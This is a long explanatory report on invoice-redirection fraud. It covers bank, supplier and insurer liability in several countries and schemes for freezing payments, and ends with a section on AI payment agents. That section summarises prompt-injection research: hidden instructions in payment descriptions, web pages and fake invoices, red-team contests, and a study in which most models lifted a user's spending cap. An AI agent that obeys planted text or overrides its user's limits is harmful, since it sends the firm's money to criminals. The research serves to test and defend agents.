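1. If the customer authorised the order, the customer bears the loss, even if a criminal deceived the person who gave it.
2. If the customer did not authorise the order, it still bears the loss if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed, such as a password and a one-time code.
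3. Even then, the customer gets its money back if it proves that the thief did not get in through its staff or anything else it controlled.

The analysis of the £48,000 payment ends at step 1 because a manager approved it. The later steps matter when a criminal gives the bank the order directly. For example, the DIFC Courts (2021) in Dubai heard a case in which a hacker used a customer's email to send payment instructions to the customer's bank. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves took $440,000 from a Missouri company that had declined its bank's offer to require two people for every transfer. A federal appeals court held that the bank did not have to refund the money.

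English law reaches a similar result. A fraudster persuaded a couple, the Philipps, to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. According to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), a police officer visited them and warned that it was a fraud, but Mrs Philipp still authorised the payments at a Barclays branch. She later sued the bank, relying on the "Quincecare duty", named after a 1992 case. A bank must not carry out an order if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person giving it is defrauding the customer, typically a director stealing from a company.

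The Court of Appeal let her claim go ahead, but the UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in July 2023. Lord Leggatt said the duty comes from the ordinary law of agency, according to Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment*. An agent has no authority to steal from the person they act for, so a bank with good reason to suspect an agent of theft has to check. A customer's authority is not in doubt when they give the order themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) quotes the court's view that extending the duty to such orders would be "inconsistent with the first principles of banking law".

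The firm is no better placed than Mrs Philipp, even though a company always acts through agents, because the manager who approved the £48,000 was honest and had authority to approve it. The duty would help the firm only if its own clerk had been working with the criminal and the bank had good reason to suspect it.

The Supreme Court let Mrs Philipp continue with a claim that Barclays, her own bank, was too slow in trying to recall the money, according to Travers Smith's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*. In 2025 the High Court struck out a similar claim by a business, CCP Graduate School, against Santander, which had received the stolen money but owed the victim no duty to try to recover it.

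### The bank that received the money

The leading American case on the receiving bank's liability closely resembles the £48,000 example. Studco Building Systems, a New York metal fabricator, bought steel from Olympic Steel, an Ohio company. In 2018 criminals posing as Olympic emailed Studco to say that Olympic had changed banks, using a domain that ended in ".net" instead of Olympic's ".com". The new account was at 1st Advantage, a credit union (a member-owned bank) in Virginia. It admits only people with local ties, so Olympic could not have joined.

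Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868.71, each marked for "Olympic Steel Inc", without phoning Olympic. The account belonged to a woman the criminals had also deceived. According to McCullagh in *Fourth Circuit*, she had answered an advertisement for a job assisting real estate professionals and thought the money came from property deals.

The credit union's software recorded that the names did not match. But it produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day without alerting anyone, and staff did not routinely read them.

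In January 2023 a federal trial judge ordered the credit union to pay Studco the full amount plus legal fees. The judge reasoned that the credit union would have known about the mismatch if it had reasonable routines for passing on information. It could not verify the customer's address when she opened the account, and large commercial payments then arrived in this new personal account with a small balance.

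The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, reversed the ruling in March 2025. Virginia, like New York, lets a receiving bank rely on the account number unless it "knows" that the name does not match. The court required actual knowledge by an individual employee. Facts scattered among several employees, or a warning nobody read, were not enough (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025, *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge*).

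1st Advantage Federal Credit Union argued that any other rule would be unworkable. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), it said its software raised a warning even when a payment to "John X" reached an account listed as "X, John". It said that reviewing every such mismatch by hand would bring the economy to "a screeching halt".

That is a good argument against reading every warning, but a bank might still be able to read some. Software can distinguish a payment with the first and last names reversed from one addressed to a steel company but sent to a private person's account, and a bank could review only large payments where the names are completely different. British and euro-area banks already compare names within seconds, though they let the payer decide whether to proceed.

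The ruling also gives banks a reason not to review fraud warnings. *Breaking Down 4th Circ. 'Actual Knowledge' Ruling For Banks* (Hail, Werlinger and Vazquez, 2025) concludes that the credit union's failure to review its warnings appears to have protected it from liability, and that banks may take on more liability as they learn more about a mismatch. Under the Studco rule, the £400,000 fraud software in the earlier example would not save a receiving bank any money, and an employee who read an alert and let the payment through could make the bank liable.

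Judge Wynn, who agreed with the outcome, thought the credit union might have known after all. Transfers abroad from the account had triggered a sanctions alert, and a compliance manager had investigated before Studco's last two payments. But Wynn thought Studco should have claimed against its own bank, which could then have claimed against the credit union. That option is limited too, because the payer's bank doesn't bear the loss if its customer had notice that payments go by account number, and the bank can give that notice in its standard terms.

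Studco asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Studco Building Systems' *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2025) lists at least 12 suspicious visits to the credit union and 33 reviews of the account. The brief also cites two rulings from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, in which judges asked whether the bank had used due diligence. The banks won both cases because the judges thought a bank could ignore names, where the law allowed it, and still be diligent. In October, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) declined to hear Studco's case.

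Other courts have begun to follow the Fourth Circuit. In June 2025 a Massachusetts court dismissed a claim by a lawyer who had wired money for a $475,000 mortgage loan to an impostor's account at Truist Bank. A second impersonator, posing as the lawyer, had written to the other side to delay discovery of the fraud. An American firm in the same position as the £48,000 firm would probably lose against both banks, unless it could find a bank employee who had noticed the wrong name and let the payment through.

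### Whether the firm still owes the supplier

A firm that loses £48,000 to a criminal normally still owes the supplier. A debtor must pay the creditor, or someone the creditor has authorised to receive the money, and a forger is neither. In *K v A* (2019), an English dispute over a commodities sale, the buyer sent the money to a fraudster's account at the seller's own bank. The High Court held that this did not count as paying the seller.

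In the Australian case *Mobius Group v Inoteq*, the court applied the same principle to a payer that had tried to check. Mobius had done electrical work for Inoteq. A hacker got into Mobius's email account and used it to send Inoteq new bank details. According to Bartier Perry's *Invoice fraud*, an Inoteq employee phoned Mobius but couldn't confirm the details because the line was poor. Inoteq then emailed to ask for proof, the hacker replied from Mobius's real account, and Inoteq paid.

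Inoteq argued that Mobius should have secured its email. In December 2024 the District Court of Western Australia found that Mobius owed Inoteq no duty of care and ordered Inoteq to pay more than A$190,000. A&O Shearman's *Business email compromise and invoice fraud* notes that the court based this finding on the facts of the case and did not rule out such a duty in other cases. Blackmore's *Liability for bank payment fraud* observes that Australian courts have decided relatively few of these disputes.

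South African courts have also favoured the creditor. In a 2024 case, Ganedhi Trading had dealt with Gripper for seven years before a forged email announced a new account. The court ordered Ganedhi to pay Gripper the outstanding R866,726.25 with interest. It noted the unexplained change of account and an email domain that didn't quite match, and said a quick phone call would have revealed the fraud, according to ITLawCo's *Gripper Company Pty Ltd v Ganedhi Trading Enterprises CC*.

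The same year, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal overturned a ruling that had ordered the law firm ENS to compensate a Mrs Hawarden, who had paid a criminal after someone intercepted her correspondence with the firm. Clyde & Co, which acted for ENS, explains in *SCA affirms limits of delictual liability and principles of wrongfulness* that ENS was not liable for her purely financial loss. Suing a supplier for careless security therefore seems no easier than disputing the debt.

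### Asking who could have prevented it

Some American courts instead ask which company was better placed to prevent the loss. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), criminals broke into email accounts on both sides of a truck sale, and the buyer wired them $570,000. A federal court in Florida put the loss on the buyer because the false instructions named a different bank, location and account holder from earlier ones, and the buyer could have phoned to check.

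In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer sold another 20 Ford Explorers for about $736,000. A hacker in the seller's email system told the buyer to wire the money to a fraudulent account, and the buyer did so and collected the cars. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sent the case back. It wanted the trial court to determine whether each side had taken ordinary care, the seller with its email and the buyer before paying, so that the loss could be divided according to fault.

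The two approaches differ most when the supplier's own systems helped the criminal:

| What happened in the £48,000 case | If the debt simply remains | If a court weighs fault |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike address, and nobody phoned the supplier | The firm pays again | The firm almost certainly pays again |
| Criminal in the firm's mailbox, and nobody phoned | The firm pays again | The firm almost certainly pays again |
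| Criminal in the supplier's mailbox, and nobody phoned | The firm pays again | The two may share the loss |
| Criminal in the supplier's mailbox and phone system, and the clerk rang the number on file | The firm pays again | The supplier may bear most of the loss |

Suppose the supplier could remove a 3% yearly chance of a £48,000 fraud by securing its mailbox for £500 a year. That would prevent an average loss of £1,440 a year. If the firm always has to pay again, the supplier recovers its £48,000 either way, so it has little financial reason to secure the mailbox beyond keeping its customers. If a court would make the supplier bear 40% of the loss, securing the mailbox would save it an average of £576 a year, more than the £500 it costs.

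A firm that bore 60% of the loss instead of all of it would still have good reason to phone to check a request. A £10 call would break even if one request in 2,880 were forged, compared with one in 4,800 if the firm bore the whole loss. Sharing the loss would therefore improve the supplier's incentives without weakening the firm's much.

The disadvantage is the cost of finding out who was at fault. The two companies would need experts to establish whose mailbox the criminal entered and how, and could easily spend more than £48,000 arguing about it. If the debt simply remains, they have much less to argue about. They can also settle the matter in advance. For example, their contract could require each company to confirm new bank details by phone before acting on them, and make a company whose mailbox is hijacked bear a set share of any loss.

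### What insurance pays

Policies against "computer fraud" don't always cover a payment that an employee was tricked into making. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), an oil company received an email with a forged letter asking it to change a supplier's bank details. An employee called the number on the letter, got confirmation and made the change. The company claimed about $2.4 million, but the Fifth Circuit held that the loss didn't result directly from the use of a computer, because the email was only one part of the scheme.

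The Sixth Circuit ruled differently in 2018, holding that Travelers had to cover about $834,000 that American Tooling Center had sent to a false account. American Tooling had already agreed to pay its supplier half the debt, with payment of the other half depending on the insurance claim.

Many insurers now sell separate cover, usually with a lower limit, for "social engineering", meaning fraud that works by deceiving staff. In *Mississippi Silicon v. Axis* (2021), a manufacturer lost just over $1 million to a forged change of bank details. Its policy covered computer fraud up to $1 million but social engineering only up to $100,000, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that the lower limit applied.

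A firm with £100,000 of social engineering cover and a £10,000 excess could recover £38,000 of a £48,000 loss. But it could lose that cover if its policy requires a call-back and nobody makes one. In *Star Title Partners v. Illinois Union* (2022), a Florida title company that had sent mortgage money to a criminal lost its claim, partly because it had not verified the instructions as its policy required.

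A strict call-back condition leaves a firm with less insurance cover than it may expect. The firm loses its cover if it skips the call, and making the call usually exposes the fraud before there is a loss to claim for. The policy therefore mainly covers fraud that a proper call fails to detect, such as when a criminal has diverted the supplier's phone line. A looser condition that accepts confirmation by email would have covered Inoteq, whose email check went to the hacker.

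In Britain, under section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally can't rely on a broken condition of this kind if the policyholder shows that breaking it could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. A firm whose clerk skipped the call can't easily use this defence, since the call would probably have exposed the fraud. But if the criminal had diverted the supplier's number, the firm could argue that calling would have made no difference.

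### From noticing to verifying

Courts still often point to clues the victim missed. The Fourth Circuit listed the grammatical errors in the emails Studco received, the wrong domain, and the oddity of an Ohio company banking at a small Virginia credit union. Studco objected that the judges were picking out these clues with hindsight. A forger using current AI tools would make no grammatical errors, and one writing from the supplier's real mailbox would also have the right domain.

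If courts asked only whether the payer should have noticed something wrong, they would excuse more payers as forgeries improved. The negligence test UK Finance proposed for refunds would have had the same effect. The supplier could reply that a new account number was reason enough to phone, however genuine the email looked.

The court in *Mobius* came closest to accepting that reply. The hacker wrote from the supplier's genuine address, so the payer, Inoteq, had no false domain to spot, but it still had to pay. Lawyers, including Holding Redlich in *Be scam aware* (2025), have read the case as making companies responsible for verifying the payment details they receive. The court did not need to go that far, because Inoteq owed the money whether or not it had been careful. The decisions in *Gripper* and *Arrow Truck* mention both the clues the payer missed and its failure to phone, so neither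 shows how a court would rule if there had been no clues.

The American rule does not require receiving banks to compare the payee's name with the name on the account, or to notice when they differ. Perfect forgeries therefore change little for these banks, because their protection doesn't depend on how the criminal wrote the message.

None of these cases involved a payer who rang the right number and reached a criminal. If the debt remains regardless of fault, that firm would have to pay the supplier another £48,000, and the call would help only with its insurance claim. A court that weighed fault would have to consider how the criminal gained control of the supplier's phone.

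## Delaying, freezing and recalling payments

A firm that has paid a criminal £48,000 and still owes its supplier the same amount may be able to get the money back if it hasn't moved through many accounts. Banks and police can sometimes freeze it in the account that first received it, or in the next one. A bank that becomes suspicious early enough can also hold the payment before sending it.

### Following the money

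The £48,000 reaches the first mule account seconds after the firm's bank releases it. The first mule splits the money among several other accounts, often at other banks, and the people who control those accounts pass it on again. Eventually someone withdraws it as cash, buys cryptocurrency with it or sends it abroad.

Suppose the clerk becomes suspicious soon after paying, and the firm's bank alerts the first mule's bank two hours after the money arrived. Each mule keeps the money for an hour, and each bank takes 20 minutes to trace it and alert the next bank.

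| Mule account | Money arrives | Money leaves | Bank gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
| Second | 11:00 | 12:00 | 12:20 |
| Third | 12:00 | 13:00 | 12:40 |

The banks catch the money in the third account because they take less time per step than the mules. If the first alert comes *L* minutes after the money arrives, each mule keeps it for *m* minutes and each bank takes *b* minutes, the banks catch it at the first account *n* for which *L* + (*n* − 1)*b* < *nm*. If the mules also took 20 minutes per step, the banks would never catch up.

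When transfers took a day, *m* was at least a day, and a victim who reported the fraud after a day and a half could still have stopped the money in the second account. Now a mule can pass the money on within minutes. It also splits at every step, so the banks have more accounts to trace, and they lose track of it once it is withdrawn as cash.

British banks could shorten their own part of the process. Frontier Economics found that large banks mainly use one system to handle fraud claims but need a second to reach other firms, and that some reports still arrive by email.

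### The FBI's Financial Fraud Kill Chain

In the United States, the FBI runs a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain to freeze stolen money:

1. The victim asks its bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, giving the full transaction details.
2. The center's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money.
3. If the team learns that the money has moved on, it asks the next banks to freeze what they can.
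4. If the money has gone abroad, the team works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FBI staff overseas and foreign police.

In August 2025, house buyers sent over $449,000 to a criminal who had impersonated their lawyers. The lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank without success. After the team intervened, the bank confirmed that it had put the full amount on hold.

The FBI started this process in 3,900 incidents in 2025. Criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. Domestic cases accounted for 3,574 of the incidents and $507 million of the frozen money.

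The 58% is not a recovery rate for all BEC, because the 3,900 incidents include other frauds, such as fake technical support and account takeover, and the FBI received over six times as many BEC complaints that year. The incidents averaged about $298,000, more than twice the average BEC complaint. Victims probably reported many of them while there was still money to freeze. Even if all the frozen money had come from BEC, it would equal only about 22% of the BEC losses reported for 2025.

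Frozen money can also take years to return to its owner. In January 2023, a Massachusetts workers' union sent $6.4 million to a criminal after receiving an email that appeared to come from its investment manager, according to the Justice Department. The money passed through intermediary accounts, some in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Nigeria, and investigators traced part of it to seven American accounts, according to The Sun Nigeria. The U.S. Attorney's Office (2025) announced the forfeiture of about $5.3 million in March 2025, more than two years after the theft.

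British figures cover all authorised fraud, so they include far more cases that victims reported late, such as fake investments discovered months afterwards. Frontier found that receiving banks returned 16% of the value of claims under the refund rule, and returned at least some money in 28% of cases. Large banks that had signed the old voluntary code got back 19% of the value, while small firms got back 5% to 6%. Frontier suggests larger banks may have better-established teams for spotting fraud and contacting other banks. A company that notices a forged invoice the same day should have a better chance of recovering its money than the average victim in these figures.

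### The flagged account in Oregon

In March 2025 an elderly house buyer in Missouri received a fraudulent email, supposedly from a title company, with instructions to send over $1.3 million. The FBI's team got the receiving account frozen and learned that other victims had paid into it. The account's owner was also the victim of an overpayment scammer, who had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

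In February 2025, a criminal posing as an employee of a contractor for the City of Portland, Oregon, got into a payment system and replaced the contractor's bank details, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025). The city's payment went to an account that an FBI team had already flagged.

When the FBI's Portland office reported the theft in April, the team searched its records, found the earlier case and alerted the receiving bank. Because of the earlier freeze, that bank asked the city's bank whether the payment instructions were valid. They weren't, and the FBI says the city's bank was able to recall the money. Prosecutors instead say that the FBI seized $6,748,680 from the account under a warrant on 16 April, and that they then asked a court for legal ownership so they could return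 it. In either version, the money was still in the account more than two weeks after the city told the police, so it is worth reporting a theft even if it seems too late.

The earlier freeze protected Portland because the criminals used the same account twice and someone had reported the first theft. The FBI's team could also search cases from many banks. British banks told Frontier that they still struggle to share such information in real time, and one small firm complained that fraudsters it blocks open accounts elsewhere.

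### Holding a payment before it leaves

British banks must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. If the firm orders its £48,000 payment on a Friday, its bank has until the end of Monday to establish those grounds and until the end of Thursday to pay or refuse.

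The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions for a delay. The bank needs some factual basis for its suspicion, and an unusual payment is only a reason to look further. It may use the delay only to contact the payer, the receiving bank, the police or others who can help it decide, and must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied. It must tell the payer why it is holding the money, unless the law forbids this or it suspects the payer. If the delay makes the payer liable for a late-payment charge, the bank has to cover it, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

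These rules cover only sterling payments within the UK. Firms too large to count as microenterprises can agree with their bank that the rules won't apply. A fifty-person firm that does so may avoid some delays, but it loses a protection that matters more to it than to a small firm, because the larger firm has no right to a refund.

The delay may achieve little if the bank only asks the clerk whether the payment is genuine, because the clerk believes the email and will say yes. The bank would learn more by asking whether anyone has called the supplier on a number already on file, or by asking the receiving bank about the account.

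The receiving bank has less freedom to delay. It can hold incoming money if releasing it would break money laundering law, or if, for reasons outside its control, it cannot find out in time whether that is the case.

### American monitoring rules

Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules for ACH transfers in the United States took effect on 20 March 2026 for all sending banks and the largest other participants. Since June, they have covered nearly all participants except consumers, according to ePayResources' *Phase 2 of Fraud Monitoring Rules in Effect* (2026).

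Businesses and banks must have procedures for spotting payments made under "false pretenses". Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* defines these as payments that someone obtains by lying about who they are, whom they represent or who owns the account. A payment prompted by the forged email about the £48,000 would count, but a payment to a seller of fake goods would not.

Receiving banks have to take part for the first time, Nacha (2026) reports. The warning signs that Nacha suggests they look for include:

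- a payment coded for a company that arrives in a consumer's account
- an unusually large payment for that account
- several similar payments in a short time
- any of these in a new or dormant account.

The account that received Studco's money showed several of these signs. A bank that spots them can delay access to the money, contact the sending bank or return the payment as "questionable".

But the rules don't require banks to check payments before processing them, and the account may be empty by the time they check the next morning. Since April 2025 a receiving bank has also had to answer a sending bank's request for a return within 10 banking days, according to Nacha's *Summary of Upcoming Rule Changes* (2024). Even an answer that meets this deadline may come after the mule has moved the money.

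The rules also leave liability between the parties unchanged. Under the Studco ruling, liability still depends on what a bank's employees know. This gives a bank a strong reason to act on a warning, but also a reason to design procedures that produce few warnings.

### Tracing money through Pix

Brazil's central bank has tried to speed up the pursuit of stolen money. Its instant payment system, Pix, has a special return mechanism for fraud, but it used to reach only the first account that received the money, so criminals could defeat it by moving the money once.

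Under the new version, the victim disputes the payment with a button in the bank's app, and the victim's bank opens a recovery request. Pix's central directory then traces the money from the original payment through mule accounts at several institutions, as a Banco Central do Brasil presentation illustrates. The banks can block any money left in those accounts. This would remove most of the 20 minutes that each bank in the earlier table spent finding the next one.

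According to Correio Braziliense (2026), victims can now get money back within 11 days, compared with up to 80 before. The central bank forecasts up to 40% fewer successful frauds. The shorter deadline doesn't show how much money the banks will find.

A receiving bank can also block a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours while it investigates, without waiting for a complaint, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. If the bank suspects that the payer is the fraudster, it can contest the refund. The mechanism excludes commercial disputes, cases between third parties acting in good faith, and payers who mistyped the destination, according to Itabira Online. Without these limits, a dishonest buyer could use the button to take back money from an honest shop.

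### False alarms

Most payments that banks investigate are probably honest. British officials expected about 0.12% of payments, or roughly 8 million, to raise a possible fraud alert, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Their estimates ranged from 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total.

Frontier counted about 416,000 fraudulent payments in the first year of the refund rule. If the officials' figures are annual and every fraudulent payment raises an alert, about 5% of alerts are correct on their best estimate of the number of alerts, and 15% on their lowest. The real share is lower, because banks miss some frauds. Even so, far fewer honest payers would face a fraud alert than a name mismatch.

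For large payments, checking alerts can be worthwhile even if most are false. If one alert in twenty is correct and each takes half an hour of staff time at £30 an hour, the bank spends £300 to stop one £48,000 theft. However, the other nineteen payers and their suppliers may wait days for legitimate payments to go through.

Frontier could not measure this burden because banks did not give it comparable figures on how many payments they hold or how many of those turn out to be genuine. One bank said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Others said they focused on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad, and one said it now stopped fewer genuine payments. Banks worried most about business customers, because a hold can delay wages, supplies or a property purchase. The Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays.

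Freezing an account can do more harm than holding a payment, because an honest customer may lose access to all their money. One consumer organisation described a victim who could hardly leave home and depended on online banking. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record why and for how long they delayed each outgoing payment, and whether they finally made it, so the regulator could collect the figures that Frontier lacked.

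### Watching accounts instead of messages

A receiving bank can notice money moving quickly through a mule account no matter how good the forgery was. In Portland's case, the criminal changed the bank details inside a payment system, and the flag on the account still worked.

Payment diversion is particularly vulnerable to this kind of monitoring. A supplier's request to pay one invoice into ten accounts would look very strange, so the first mule account usually has to receive the whole £48,000 before the criminal can split it.

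Criminals can make the payment look more normal by using an older account or a company's account that regularly receives large sums. They can also leave the money in the account for a few days, but this gives the victim more time to report the theft.

Forgery can still defeat a hold at the sending bank, because that bank has to ask the payer. A criminal could warn the clerk that the bank may query the payment, or phone the clerk while posing as the bank. The receiving bank's evidence is harder to manipulate, and the bank has a reason to use it because it now pays half of each refund under the British rule.

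### Forged identities and recruited mules

AI may help criminals more with opening accounts to receive stolen money than with forging messages. Many banks open accounts remotely by comparing a photo of an identity document with a selfie or short video. Software that can imitate a finance chief on a video call might also produce a face to match a forged document. *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* lists fake identification documents among the tools that scammers use, along with voice clones and videos. There seem to be no public figures on how often forged identities get through these checks.

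If forged accounts became cheap, criminals could use each one only once. Flags like the one in Oregon would catch less fraud, because no earlier victim would have reported the account. Monitoring for large payments into new accounts would still work, but banks would have to stop more payments to honest customers with new accounts, such as a new business receiving its first big payment.

Better identity checks would not stop criminals who trick real people into lending their accounts, as in the Missouri and Studco cases. AI could help criminals write to more such people and keep up more conversations at once. Several British banks told Frontier that they now use machine learning to screen applicants, and some also look for second-generation mules, whose accounts receive money from other mules. These banks sometimes freeze a mule's whole account even when they think the owner doesn't know what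 the money is.

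## How software agents that pay bills can be deceived

A criminal with a mule account still has to get someone to pay into it, and some companies now leave part of the decision to pay to software. A payment agent is AI software that a person or firm has authorized to choose, prepare or send payments. Arzu Abbasova of RUSI, a British security think tank, warns in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help.

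### What payment agents do

Ramp, an American company that sells software for managing business spending, lets a firm connect the inbox where its suppliers send invoices to a software agent. The agent reads each email, filters out duplicates and anything outside the firm's policy, and drafts bills from the rest. If the firm allows it, the agent also turns a draft into a bill by itself when the draft passes the policy checks and the agent has handled that supplier's recent bills accurately. The bills still go to the firm's usual approvers.

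The software also pays some invoices itself. It creates a virtual card for the exact amount and enters the card details on the supplier's payment website on the due date. This payment doesn't use the supplier's account number, so a forged change of bank details can't redirect it, but a false web address could.

Other agents work earlier in the process. In April 2026 Ramp launched agents that find suppliers and review contract terms (Bramwell, 2026, *Ramp Rolls Out AI Agents for Procurement*). BILL, another American company, announced an agent that requests and checks suppliers' tax forms, according to NYSSCPA, a society of New York accountants. Consumers can use shopping agents, for which Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Each purchase under AP2 leaves mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what the user allowed and what the agent bought.

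Ramp says its agents found more than $1 million of fraud before invoices reached approvers. It also says the agents made 90,000 approval recommendations and customers accepted 90% of them. That acceptance rate could mean the recommendations were good, or that people had stopped checking them.

### The £48,000 invoice with an agent

Suppose the firm gives an agent the clerk's work and lets it pay invoices of up to £50,000 without asking anyone.

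| Moment | What the agent does | What the criminal wrote | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, the email | Reads the request | All of it | Nothing yet |
| Monday, the change | Replaces the supplier's bank details | The new sort code and account number | Where every later payment goes |
| Friday, the check | Compares the invoice with the order | Nothing, because the invoice is real | Whether the firm pays |
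| Friday, the release | Sends £48,000 | The account number saved on Monday | Where the money is |

On Monday, the criminal's text causes the agent to change the bank details in the supplier's record. On Friday, the agent checks a genuine invoice, finds nothing wrong and pays the criminal. The £50,000 limit doesn't stop the payment, because the firm owes the supplier the money.

The original firm had a clerk and a manager, but an agent with access to the inbox, the supplier records and the bank does both jobs. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that such access can merge financial controls built up over decades into a single identity. Having a manager approve payments helps less if the manager reads only the agent's summary, because the agent wrote it from the criminal's email.

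### False requests and hidden instructions

The agent may accept a false request that looks ordinary, as the clerk did. It may also follow an instruction that a criminal has placed in an email, attachment or web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can treat part of a document as an instruction.

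Almost any text that an outsider can write may carry such an instruction. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on a Dutch bank's app in which the researchers sent a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could then deliver a phishing message inside the bank's app.

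Criminals have begun trying to deceive AI agents with hidden text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another security company, Sublime Security, saw fake invoices for about $88,000 that also carried invisible instructions for AI software. A financial controller who opened the email saw ordinary invoice fraud, with a fake reply chain and an expiring discount.

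Developers can train a model to ignore commands in documents, but this training does not help when a message contains false information instead of a command. If a fraudster sends an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks, an agent that updates the supplier's record is doing its normal job, but with a false account number.

### Tests of hidden instructions

An early test, *AgentDojo* (2024), gives a model a simulated bank account with 11 tools and 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file. Researchers then plant one of nine instructions in the material the model reads, for example to send as much money as possible to an attacker's account.

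The test has weaknesses. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that the planted text sometimes replaces the bill, so even an agent that resists the attack can't finish its task. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which no attack succeeded under the default prompt, but the agents often put off financial actions when the task left out details. An agent can therefore score well by not paying bills, which makes it of little use to a firm.

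People tried to break 22 AI models in a public contest in March and April 2025, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). A later contest attracted 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To win, they had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, get it to hide this from the user in its final reply.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successful attacks, about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded most often, 4.8% of the time, against agents that used tools in areas such as finance and shopping. Attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to trigger, advantages criminals would rarely have. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off.

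Newer models do better, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison:

| Test | Model | Tries allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Counted per attempt | 8.5% |
| Public contest | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Counted per attempt | 0.5% |
| Operating a computer screen, without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer screen, without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
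| Test by the security firm Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Test by the security firm Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 show how much repetition helps an attacker, but later models have made them out of date. The Decoder gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan has repeated its public contest through August 2026 with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

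Spending limits are less reliable if the agent can change them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed a user's policies and lifted the spending cap, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### Tests of false requests

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave agents an inbox to manage, with no hidden instructions in the emails. For each email, the agent chose an action such as reporting it, replying or providing information. All six agents in the first test caught every phishing email from older public collections.

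The researchers then had software revise its recipe for writing phishing emails, keeping the changes that fooled each agent more. Four of the six agents did much worse, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held up fairly well. The researchers also wrote a single recipe for all agents and tested it on nine more agents. Four of those nine caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of them.

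The successful emails tended to present the request as the next step in work already under way. When the researchers used authority and urgency instead, the two agents they tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, caught every email. Staff training teaches people to look for authority and urgency, but the forged email about the £48,000 has neither.

The rates come from small batches of emails, and the researchers scored only the actions the agents chose and the replies they drafted. In the published example, the sender wanted a software access code, not a payment.

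Experiments on AP2 come closer to payment fraud. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested a shopping agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking it for basketball shoes. After an attacker planted an instruction in a product description, the agent ranked the attacker's shoes first in all ten trials. In a separate test, a malicious user got another customer's data in two of ten trials.

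Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran much larger tests with newer models. In one test, the merchant gave the agent no instructions but made false claims, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one.

| Model | Recommended the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67% |
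| GPT-5.5 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |

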